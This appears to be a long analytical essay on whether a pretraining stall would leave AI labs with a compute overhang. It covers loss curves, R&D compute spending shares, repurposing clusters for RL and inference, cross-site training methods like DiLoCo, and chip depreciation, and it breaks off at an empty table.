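Capability scores did not start improving faster when loss did. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in early 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index. In a December 5 research note, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering, as well as in loss. Progress in using those tokens can raise scores while loss barely changes, and the balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. If the indexes are accurate, OpenAI's return to larger or better pretraining kept progress at roughly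 its earlier pace without producing a jump. This is some evidence against the most dramatic versions of the overhang worry.

### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic responded to OpenAI with its own figures on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published a loss curve that runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. The heights of the two companies' curves can't be compared because each company tests on its own data, so *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) compares only their shapes. The companies' tokenizers also differ, and Anthropic's splits text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

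Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. According to Techkoll's account of METR's analysis, this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If pretraining had reached a limit in 2023, both companies' losses should have flattened. The difference suggests that the slowdown came largely from OpenAI's choices or difficulties.

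The two companies also made other gains at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the capability index by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL caused both speed-ups and reached Anthropic a year later, though many people credit the later one to AI agents that help with research.

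Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities, though compute may still be the most important resource for AI research.

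Under the imaginary lab's assumptions, a 10^26 FLOP training run takes three months on about 43,000 H100s. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has 200,000 chips of that generation, enough for four such runs at once. If none of Anthropic's runs had exceeded 10^26 FLOP, that site alone would give the company an overhang of about 0.67. The true figure could be lower, because "most" doesn't rule out some much larger runs.

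Kaplan's figures also distinguish progress in pretraining from growth in the size of training runs, which discussions of a stall tend to combine. A lab can keep improving its pretraining without making its runs much larger if its algorithms and data get better quickly enough. Its loss would keep falling and nobody would speak of a stall, but its final training runs would need only a small part of the hardware it had ordered. The size of the runs therefore matters more to the overhang question than whether pretraining is still making progress.

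### Why a longer stall could turn out differently

OpenAI's pretraining slowdown did not leave it with surplus chips. Epoch AI estimates that its spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Experiments and RL used some of the new capacity, and serving customers used much of the rest.

Labs may find it harder to use all their chips in a lasting stall. RL happened to become productive just as larger pretraining runs lost their appeal, and it used so little compute at first that labs could increase the amount many times over. If RL had also stopped producing gains, the same chips would have had fewer uses. Labs were also short of compute when the talk of a stall began, so they had a backlog of other work for whatever pretraining didn't need. Most of them expected to return to larger runs, so they had a reason to keep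 ordering hardware. A lab that had given up on larger runs for good would presumably have tried to cancel some of those orders.

The slowdown was also shorter than the two to three years it takes to build a very large data center. About 16 months passed between the first headlines in the fall of 2024 and February 2026, when OpenAI's loss curve began to improve again. If a lab had lost confidence in pretraining when the headlines appeared, some of the sites it had already ordered would still have been under construction in February 2026.

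## How much compute would smaller pretraining runs free?

OpenAI's pretraining slowdown left no surplus chips, partly because the runs that produce released models take up only a small part of a lab's compute. Canceling every final training run in 2024 would have freed about 7 percent of OpenAI's compute spending that year. The figure would be several times larger if OpenAI had also dropped the experiments that prepare for large runs, but outsiders don't know how much those cost.

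### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI based its breakdown on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. According to press reports, these listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. It combined training and research into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) because it didn't know how OpenAI distinguishes them. With inference, the total is $6.8 billion.

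Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, by far the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Mid-range values give 63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12, or about $390 million. Adding the final runs of the other models released between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025 brings the total to roughly $500 million.

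These estimates are very uncertain. GPT-4.5 would have cost $130 million if all three inputs were at the low end, and $1.2 billion, or 17 percent of OpenAI's compute spending, if all three were at the high end. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the share for all final runs would fall from 7 to about 6 percent. The documents also rely on projections for the last quarter of 2024 and presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

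### Two Chinese companies for comparison

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them with OpenAI:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
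| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For most of the Chinese models, they converted estimates of training compute into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The factor of 3,600 converts peak speed from operations per second to operations per hour. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilization and price. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without them, the share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This figure is somewhat too low because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments behind them.

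These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations performed are probably higher. Experiments use chips less efficiently, since jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers debug. If final runs reached 30 percent utilization and other research only 15 percent, the 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D spending that went to final runs would correspond to about 18 percent of the operations. Spending is the better guide to the overhang, because a chip that sits idle during debugging is still unavailable for other work.

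The estimates also include RL and other later training for each released model, so pretraining alone used less compute than these figures suggest.

### From 7 percent to 40 percent

OpenAI's final runs took 9.6 percent of $5 billion, or $480 million, which is 7 percent of the $6.8 billion total. A lab that shrank its runs without giving them up would free less than that.

But labs do many experiments only to prepare for a large run. Before committing to one, a lab tests the planned design at smaller scales. Epoch AI calls these tests derisking runs and counts them as R&D rather than as part of the final run. A lab that stopped building larger models would need fewer of them. The table shows what happens if a lab cuts different shares of the remaining $4.52 billion of R&D along with the final runs, and moves all the freed compute to its other research.

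| Share of other R&D that also disappears | Compute freed, as a share of the total | Growth in the remaining research | Equivalent growth of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 1.1 times | 1 month |
| A quarter | 24% | 1.5 times | 4 months |
| Half | 40% | 2.2 times | 9 months |

The last column assumes that compute triples every year, the rate at which OpenAI's compute spending is growing according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's is quadrupling. While compute grows this fast, canceling every final run would give the remaining research about as much extra compute as the lab gets from a month of growth. If a stall also stopped this growth, the freed compute would matter more because it would be the main source of new capacity for research.

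The 7 percent is also an average over the year. GPT-4.5 probably trained from about May to September 2024, when OpenAI had roughly 200,000 H100e if its fleet grew steadily. A cluster of 63,000 chips would have been nearly a third of that fleet. Canceling such a run frees a large block of connected chips for several months, which is more useful for testing an idea at scale than the same number of chip-hours scattered through the year.

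### How the split changed in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025 fits the company's leaked accounts. TechSpot reports that R&D cost $19.18 billion that year, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, presumably mostly for compute. Sacra, an investor research firm, puts inference at $8.4 billion in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. If both figures for 2026 are right, inference will take less than a third of that year's compute spending.

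Anthropic's compute spending leans further toward research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the 2026 spending went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

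These accounts separate research compute from compute used to serve customers, but they don't separate final training runs from experiments. For Anthropic, the share going to final runs can be roughly estimated from Kaplan's figure of fewer than 10^26 operations for most 2026 Claude models. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 93 million H100-hours, which cost between $190 million and $460 million at $2 to $5 an hour. Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on R&D compute in half a year, so one such run would be at most 4 to 10 percent of that, depending on the hourly price. A few unusually large runs could raise the total, but final runs were probably still a minority of research spending.

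A lab may rent out spare capacity instead of using it for research, as SpaceX does with Anthropic. That rent nearly matches the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's space and connectivity businesses combined, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Any lab with freed chips would have to weigh its own experiments against similar offers.

### What researchers could do with the freed compute

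Labs already spend most of their research compute on experiments at various scales, on generating synthetic data (training material written by models) and on models they never release. With more chips, they could do more of each. They could also test promising ideas at larger scales before deciding whether to drop them, since some ideas work only in large runs.

Running more experiments in parallel is the easiest way to use many chips at once, but it has diminishing returns. Suppose each new idea has a 1 percent chance of working, independently of the others. A lab that tests 100 ideas has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works. That chance rises to 67 percent if the freed compute lets the lab test 111 ideas, and to 89 percent if it lets the lab test 221. These chances would be lower if the ideas shared a flaw, or if researchers had already tried the best ideas and had only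 worse ones left for the extra chips.

Running experiments in parallel also doesn't shorten a line of research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. If a line of research needs ten week-long experiments in sequence, a lab with twice as many chips can pursue two lines at once, but each still takes ten weeks unless the extra chips also speed up each experiment.

Running more experiments also produces more false successes, because some results look good by chance. A lab would have to use part of the freed compute to repeat its most promising experiments, which leaves less for new ideas.

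### Is research short of compute, people or ideas?

Anthropic's spending suggests that compute is scarce. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its longer contracts. That was about half of the $9.863 billion that Sacra's *Anthropic* gives for the whole quarter. Anthropic must have had valuable uses for more chips to pay such prices. But its revenue also grew 47 percent that quarter, so it may have needed much of the extra compute for customers.

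*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) more directly tests how efficiently AI models and human experts choose experiments, using eight open-ended AI research tasks such as selecting pretraining data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The person or model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

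They measure a model's skill by a compute multiplier:

multiplier = compute the expert needs for a given score / compute the model needs for the same score

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It could therefore use about 17 hours of chip time to match a result that took the best expert 40 hours. The multiplier among leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

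Choosing experiments better can thus save far more compute than canceling final runs would free. A lab whose researchers improved from the expert's level to Opus 5.5's would gain a factor of 2.3 on tasks like these, while canceling final runs would give its remaining research a factor of 1.1 in the first row of the table above. The two gains are not quite comparable. TasteVal measures serial compute, so its multiplier of 2.3 means getting the same result in less time on the same chip, while freed chips mostly allow more experiments in parallel.

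The study's costs also show that the bottleneck depends on the size of the experiment. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, of which at most $100 was for the chip, at $2.50 an hour. Most of the rest was salary, so a lab running experiments this small runs out of people long before chips. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 in total. As models take over this work, the same budget pays for about 30 times as many attempts, and compute becomes a more likely bottleneck. For an experiment on tens of thousands of chips, the hardware costs far more than the labor, whether experts or models do the work.

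Extra compute can also go to the AI that does the research. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4 and the total cost rose by 53 percent. The interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the multiplier may not have risen.

It is less clear that models can supply new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' chosen solutions by originality. They found no component that was missing from the published literature, either in these solutions or in about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so the tasks may not require invention. The tasks have a clear score, fast feedback and a fixed problem, while someone looking for a successor to pretrained transformers has to decide which problem to work on. When the researchers withheld the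 scoring method on four tasks, the models' multipliers fell by about half, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

Choosing between research proposals is hard for people too. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and its developers estimate that human researchers agree with the preferred answers 77 percent of the time. The best model in the original test chose the preferred answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Before the human raters discussed the proposals, their scores matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time. If experts often disagree about which ideas are promising, it is reasonable to try many of them, and freed compute would let researchers test more.

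Running more experiments may also improve researchers' judgment. *Research is exploration* argues that people develop a sense for good experiments by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and that this sense becomes outdated as the field changes. On that view, a stall that forced researchers to abandon familiar methods would make their existing judgment less useful, and they would need many experiments to rebuild it.

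This suggests that freed compute would help most with ideas that researchers already have but lack the compute to test at a convincing scale. It would help least if nobody had a promising idea, since researchers would then mostly use the extra chips to try more variations on known methods.

### Would the next method arrive sooner?

The search for a successor method would probably speed up somewhat, but by a smaller factor than its compute grows. Suppose the search would take three years at the old rate of research, with half of that time spent on steps that must be done in sequence and the other half on work whose duration would halve if compute doubled. If the lab frees only the compute used for its final runs, the search takes about 34 months instead of 36. If it also redirects half of its other R&D compute, the search takes about 26 months.

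The change in what researchers work on could matter more than the number of chips. In the 26-month case, most of the gain comes from experiments that used to prepare larger pretraining runs and now test alternatives. The people who designed those experiments would also be free to work on alternatives. But a stall could frighten investors, and a lab that needed cash might rent out the freed chips or reduce its compute bill instead.

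The rise of RL in 2024 is one example of a new direction that did not have to wait for freed compute. The advance came at about the time GPT-4.5's training run probably ended, so most of the experiments behind it must have happened while that run was still using its share of OpenAI's chips. But RL builds on pretrained models, so its rise is weaker evidence about how labs would find a method to replace them.

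A faster search would make the overhang smaller if labs kept adding hardware. When a fleet triples every year and the largest run stays the same size, log₁₀(C_T / C_max) rises by about 0.48 a year. Finding the method after 26 months instead of 36 would reduce the overhang by about 0.4. The lab would also have newer chips when it found the method, and fewer of its orders would have lapsed.

If the lab stopped adding hardware when the stall began, an earlier discovery would hardly change the overhang. In either case, the chips used for the search would be among the easiest to redirect, because the lab could pause its own experiments without breaking a contract or turning away a customer.

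## Can a cluster built for pretraining run other AI work, and switch back?

A cluster built for pretraining can also run RL and inference, though some of its equipment is then little used. A lab that pauses its experiments gets the chips back quickly, but it can use them for one large training run only if a fast enough network connects them. A pretraining cluster already has that network. Chips used for RL or inference are harder to switch to pretraining when they are in small groups or at distant sites.

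### What a pretraining cluster needs

In pretraining, all the chips work on the same update to one model. Each group of chips takes a different batch of text and calculates a gradient, which shows how each parameter should change. The groups then average their gradients, adjust the parameters and start the next step together. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each group also divides the model among its chips, which must exchange intermediate results many times per step.

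The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection pretrained Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips in 22 days. Each rack holds 72 chips, and links inside a rack are about 18 times as fast as links between racks, so Reflection kept the heaviest data traffic inside the racks.

Chips working on the same job pause at the same time to exchange results, and their power use drops whenever they do, as engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia describe in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop at about 80 percent within milliseconds for an H100. The power use of a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts every few seconds, much faster than a power plant can adjust. Training sites therefore need batteries or capacitors to smooth the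 load, or software that keeps the chips busy with useless work during the pauses.

A single failed chip can stop a whole training run. Reflection's run recovered from 103 interruptions in about 20 days, or about one every five hours. Larger clusters fail more often. If each of 150,000 chips failed once a year, the cluster would have a failure every three and a half minutes. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated such a cluster and found that an ordinary run would spend only 72 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 88 percent for a run that could continue on fewer chips after a failure.

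### How an RL training loop uses the chips

Reflection also trained Beam with RL, on about 10,500 GB300 chips in the same type of rack. In the RL loop, the model first generates rollouts. On a programming task, for example, it writes a command, a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. Automated tests then score the finished rollout. On some tasks, a second model also reviews the rollouts that passed and can reject them.

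Next, a separate group of chips uses the scored rollouts to calculate how to change the model's parameters, also called weights. This step resembles pretraining because the chips must combine their gradients. Finally, the chips that generate rollouts copy the new weights from the training chips' memory, and the loop continues with the updated model.

In the largest configuration, 1,920 chips did the training and 8,576 generated rollouts. So about 82 percent of the chips were running inference, which needs much less communication between racks than pretraining.

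### Why producing tokens uses so little of a chip's speed

Inference has two phases. The model first reads the prompt, and it can process all the prompt's tokens at once. It then produces its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

A chip's speed in each phase depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, a ratio of about 295 operations per byte. Below that ratio, the chip's arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

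Suppose an H100 runs a model with 10 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. To produce a token, the chip reads all 20 billion bytes of weights, which takes 6 milliseconds. It also does about two operations per parameter, according to the formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure. Those 20 billion operations take only 0.02 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3 percent of the time.

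The usual remedy is to produce tokens for many users at once, so that the chip can read the weights once and apply them to every sequence in the batch. With 32 sequences, it does 32 operations per byte and reaches about 11 percent of its peak speed. In theory, it would reach its peak with 295 sequences.

Long contexts make such large batches impossible. Each sequence needs its own working memory, called the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again. If the cache takes 130,000 bytes per token, a sequence of 10,000 tokens needs 1.3 billion bytes. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory, and the weights take 20 billion, which leaves room for only 46 such sequences. To generate one new token for each sequence, the chip reads all 80 billion bytes and does 920 billion operations on the weights. That is about 12 operations per byte, which limits the chip to about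 4 percent of its peak speed. Arithmetic on the cached text raises this figure slightly.

A chip reads a prompt much more efficiently than it generates tokens, because it can load each weight from memory once and apply it to every token in the prompt. With a 2,000-token prompt, that gives about 2,000 operations per byte loaded. Training also processes many tokens at once. So memory speed usually limits token generation, while arithmetic speed usually limits prompt reading and training.

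Beam needs even larger batches because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Together, the tokens in a large batch use nearly every part of the model, so the chips read all 501 billion parameters but do arithmetic with only about 23 billion of them per token. By the same calculation, the batch would need about 6,300 sequences to keep H100s fully busy. Operators spread such a model over many chips, which exchange tokens, so inference can make good use of the fast links inside a rack even if it needs little from the network between racks.

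### How much of their speed chips really use

Measured utilization is often lower than the 30 percent assumed for the imaginary lab. Reflection's pretraining run reached 21 percent of peak speed when running smoothly and averaged 18 percent including slow restarts. Only 77 percent of the run's total time went to steps that counted toward the finished model. Multiplying 18 percent by 77 percent gives about 14 percent of peak speed over the whole run.

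Reflection was a newcomer, but Nvidia had similar trouble in its own clusters. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Nvidia engineers, reports that training averaged about 20 percent of peak speed over two weeks, compared with the 35 to 50 percent they consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported their utilization. One job that reported 54 percent was running at 26 percent because its software had miscounted the operations.

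| Work | Utilization | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, *Beam Model Technical Report* | 21% | Share of peak speed during smooth running |
| Further training of Beam on texts of up to 32,000 tokens | 13.7% | Share of peak speed |
| Further training of Beam on texts of up to 512,000 tokens | 7.7% | Share of peak speed |
| RL, Denain and Wu | 5–20% | Assumed share of peak speed |
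| Inference, Gao and colleagues | 18.9% | Activity of the chip's processing units |

Denain and Wu assumed their RL figure rather than measuring it, and the appendix to their article uses a lower range of 1 to 10 percent. The inference figure comes from *ROSE*, in which Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed a day of real customer requests on eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The processing units were active 18.9 percent of the time, but they could have performed a smaller share of the operations possible. Much of the unused capacity came from keeping enough chips for sudden peaks in demand.

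A chip that moves from pretraining to inference will therefore often do less arithmetic, even if customers keep it busy all day. Anyone who measures a fleet's use by adding up its operations would mistake this drop for idle capacity.

### Reducing the waiting time

In the simplest form of RL, generation and training take turns, and training can't start until the slowest rollout is finished. Gao and colleagues found that three-quarters of the rollouts in their tests were done within 30 percent of the time the slowest one took, and chips that finished early sat idle. In another system, waiting for data took up to 60 percent of each training cycle, according to *ReFlow* (2026).

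Asynchronous RL lets training and rollout generation run at the same time on separate groups of chips. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system in which the training chips take whichever rollouts are ready, while the generating chips pause only to install new weights. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) reports that this arrangement cut the time per step on a software engineering task from 1,164 to 572 seconds. On the largest clusters tested, the asynchronous system in *Laminar* (2025) averaged 3.34 times the throughput of competing systems, some of which were also asynchronous.

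The disadvantage is that some rollouts come from an older version of the model, which can make training less effective, so generating more rollouts per hour may not improve the model proportionally. *TIDE* (2026) proposes another way to use the idle chips, which is to move the unfinished rollouts onto fewer chips and start training on the chips this frees.

Inference providers can also process prompts on some servers and generate tokens on others. Gao and colleagues describe this mainly as a way to keep response times steady, since a long prompt can otherwise delay answers to other users. Because the two phases differ in arithmetic intensity, a lab with several kinds of chips might also benefit from using those with the most arithmetic speed for prompts and those with the fastest memory for tokens.

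During RL with tools, the model reads a lot of text because it has to process the result of every command. In Gao and colleagues' tests, prompt tokens made up 77 to 86 percent of all tokens. Chips bought for pretraining should therefore suit this work better than the example of generating tokens one at a time suggests.

### What a former pretraining cluster lacks or wastes

Location is probably a minor problem for running inference on a pretraining cluster. Developers can build large training campuses wherever there is power, while inference is driving construction in or near cities, where it can respond faster (McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads*). But a connection between distant regions adds only tens of milliseconds, and even a strict service target may allow two seconds before the first token appears. Rollouts and overnight jobs are even less sensitive to delay. A remote site would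 be poorly suited to live speech and similar uses that need an immediate response.

The network between racks is a bigger waste. A customer who only wants inference has no reason to pay extra for it, although its cost is already sunk. Power-smoothing equipment is also less useful, since inference doesn't cause the same swings in power use, according to the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

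Memory can be a limit on older chips. Beam's weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but a standard server with eight H100s has only 640. At 8 bits the weights fit, leaving about 140 gigabytes for the KV caches of all the server's users. The lab could spread the model over more servers, but the servers would have to communicate over slower links.

RL can also be short of CPUs, which do most of the computing in its sandboxes. A pretraining cluster has few to spare, because its CPUs mainly supply data to the AI chips. Reflection got around this by running its sandboxes in more than 20 other clusters, across two cloud companies and four regions. Sandboxes exchange little more than commands and results with the model, so they can be far from it. A lab could presumably rent this capacity much faster than rebuild its own site.

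None of these problems would stop the imaginary lab from moving most of its 200,000 chips to RL and inference. The overhang depends more on whether the lab could later move them back to pretraining.

### Gathering chips for one large run

If the 200,000 chips stay at the original site and the lab maintains the network and power equipment, switching them back to pretraining is mostly a matter of software. The lab still has to choose the right chips, because assigning machines to a job at random on a 512-chip cluster can cause network congestion that makes training two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The lab would want to clear whole neighboring blocks, which may mean moving some customers' work to other machines first.

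A slowdown on that scale would still leave more than half of the overhang. If poor connections cut the full site's training speed by a factor of two to three, the lab could still do a run 3.3 to 5 times as large as any before it, and the overhang would fall from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.70.

Labs already train across several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) reports that Meta has run jobs on more than 100,000 chips this way since it pretrained Llama 4. Each building trains on different data, so the buildings mainly exchange gradients. They can send part of the gradient while still calculating the rest. About 11 percent of the network traffic passes between buildings.

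Longer distances require a different setup. Meta's regions can be more than 200 kilometers apart, with slower connections that lose more than 20 times as many data packets as those inside a building. The best way to divide the work also depends on the model. When Li and colleagues cut the bandwidth between two test clusters to a sixteenth, a conventional model trained 28 percent faster if each cluster held a full copy of it. For a model with 128 experts, splitting the layers between the clusters was 49 percent faster. A lab that gathered chips for a new kind of model would have to work out the best division again.

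Other companies have also trained across sites. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* collects statements that Google trained Gemini at several sites and that OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Nvidia reports training a 340-billion-parameter model on thousands of chips in separate data centers, at 96 percent scaling efficiency. At that efficiency, the imaginary lab's overhang would fall only from 1.00 to 0.98.

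These companies had good connections between their sites. Microsoft's network for linking AI data centers carries up to 400 terabits a second, according to Lockwood. Split among 200,000 chips, that is 2 gigabits a second each, while Reflection had 400 per chip between racks. A lab whose inference sites have only ordinary connections would have far less bandwidth.

### Training over slow connections

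Google DeepMind has been developing a method for this situation, called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without exchanging anything. The system then compares each copy with its starting point and averages the changes:

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θₘ,old − θₘ,new)

M is the number of copies, and θₘ stands for the parameters of copy m before and after its H steps. The system uses the average change, Δ, to update a shared model, then sends the updated model back to every site. Exchanging results every H steps instead of every step reduces the total data exchanged by a factor of H.

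The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends one at a time while training continues. It also doesn't wait for every site, so a failed or slow one no longer stops the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that simulated training across eight data centers needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for the conventional method.

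Google DeepMind also used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. At those speeds, sending the model's weights once takes 38 to 96 seconds, and conventional training would exchange about as much data at every step. Decoupled DiLoCo was more than 20 times faster than conventional training.

Such a method could help a lab use chips as they become available. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a run that began with four groups of chips and temporarily grew to 16. Their method finished in 62 percent of the time it needed with four groups throughout, whereas conventional training with the same extra chips took 80 percent. They also combined two generations of Google's chips without making the faster ones wait. The method thus addresses both problems that SpaceX reportedly had at Colossus 1.

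But the published tests are small. In one of the longest, a model with 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens did about as well as with conventional training. That took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. The results didn't get worse as the models grew, but a lab would still be taking a risk if it first tried the method at full scale after a breakthrough.

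Each site also has to hold and train a complete copy of the model. Training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights. A model of Beam's size needs about 8,000 gigabytes, or the memory of 100 H100s, not counting the data it is processing, so an eight-chip inference server could not take part on its own. The method suits a lab with several large inference clusters much better than one with thousands of small ones.

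A very large training run could be spread across distant sites if it were planned in advance. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites and judges it technically feasible. But the plan includes new data centers and a 4,800-kilometer fiber network, so the run could not start within weeks of a discovery. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that decentralized developers training over the public internet are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

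Some inference chips would also add little to pretraining even with a perfect network. Nvidia's H20, designed for China under American export limits, has faster memory than the H100 but only about 15 percent of its arithmetic speed. It generates tokens well, but a lab would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100 in pretraining.

### How long a switch takes

Switching from one inference model to another can take seconds. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Ant Group that moves an unused model's weights into the server's main memory. Releasing the chips takes about one second. Reactivating the model takes about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes to start it from scratch.

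By one estimate, Ant could have lent out 38 percent of the chip time on 1,100 H20s that served less popular models. This is an upper limit because it assumes other work is always ready to fill the gaps. If restoring service took four minutes, less than 8 percent would be available, because returning customers would have to wait too long.

This spare time is much more useful for RL than for pretraining. The typical gap lasted about a minute, and customers needed each chip back about 99 times a day. An RL system can move a few rollouts elsewhere when that happens, but a pretraining run would keep stopping. More than half of the spare time fell in gaps of over an hour, but a large pretraining run would need thousands of chips free at once. Gao and colleagues raised RL throughput by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3 by running rollouts on partly used inference servers, though only with small models and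 at most 64 chips in those servers.

Those rollouts need updated weights after each training step. Sending all the weights to another cluster could take up to 145 seconds, but more than 95 percent of them typically don't change in a step. Gao and colleagues got the time below 20 seconds by sending only the changes, even over a fairly slow connection.

A large training run takes longer to start. After an interruption, Reflection's pretraining took a median of 9.7 minutes to complete its first new step and about an hour to get back to nearly full speed.

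| Switch | Time |
|---|---|
| Waking a stored inference model | about 4 seconds |
| Sending new weights to another cluster | under 20 to 145 seconds |
| Starting an inference model from scratch | over 4 minutes |
| Restarting a tested pretraining run | about an hour to nearly full speed |

The last row assumes that the software already works on the cluster. Reflection's run spent only 73 percent of its time on useful steps for about the first 18 days, then 92 percent after engineers relaunched it with a set of fixes. A lab returning to pretraining after a year or two of other work might need a similar period of repairs, probably longer if the new method required new software. It could do some of the repairs on a small part of the cluster while still using the other chips to serve customers.

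So if the imaginary lab's chips stay at one well-connected site, the technical switch would probably take days or weeks. The three months' notice on the 80,000 chips it rents out would take longer, and the lab could prepare its software during that time.

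## How long do AI chips keep their value?

The imaginary lab could gather its chips for one large run within a few months, but a successor method might not appear for years. Whether the chips will still be useful by then depends on their physical life, which lasts until they fail, and their economic life, which lasts until they earn less than they cost to run. Investors argue mostly about a third lifetime, the accounting life, the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's purchase price in its books.

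### How companies spread the cost

Most large buyers use straight-line depreciation, which records an equal part of the price as an expense in each year of the chips' expected life. Suppose the lab paid $40,000 per H100, including a share of the servers, network and storage, as Zeoli (2026) assumes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* Its 200,000 chips then cost $8 billion. The annual expense is $1.33 billion if the lab assumes a six-year life and $2.67 billion if it assumes three years. The shorter life therefore lowers reported profit by $1.33 billion a year, although the chips and their price are the same. If the lab later changes its estimate, it spreads the remaining cost over the new remaining life and does not change the accounts for earlier years.

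*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the useful lives that five large buyers give in their latest annual reports. None of the buyers lists AI chips separately, so the figures cover servers and similar equipment as a whole.

| Company | Server life | Last reported change | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
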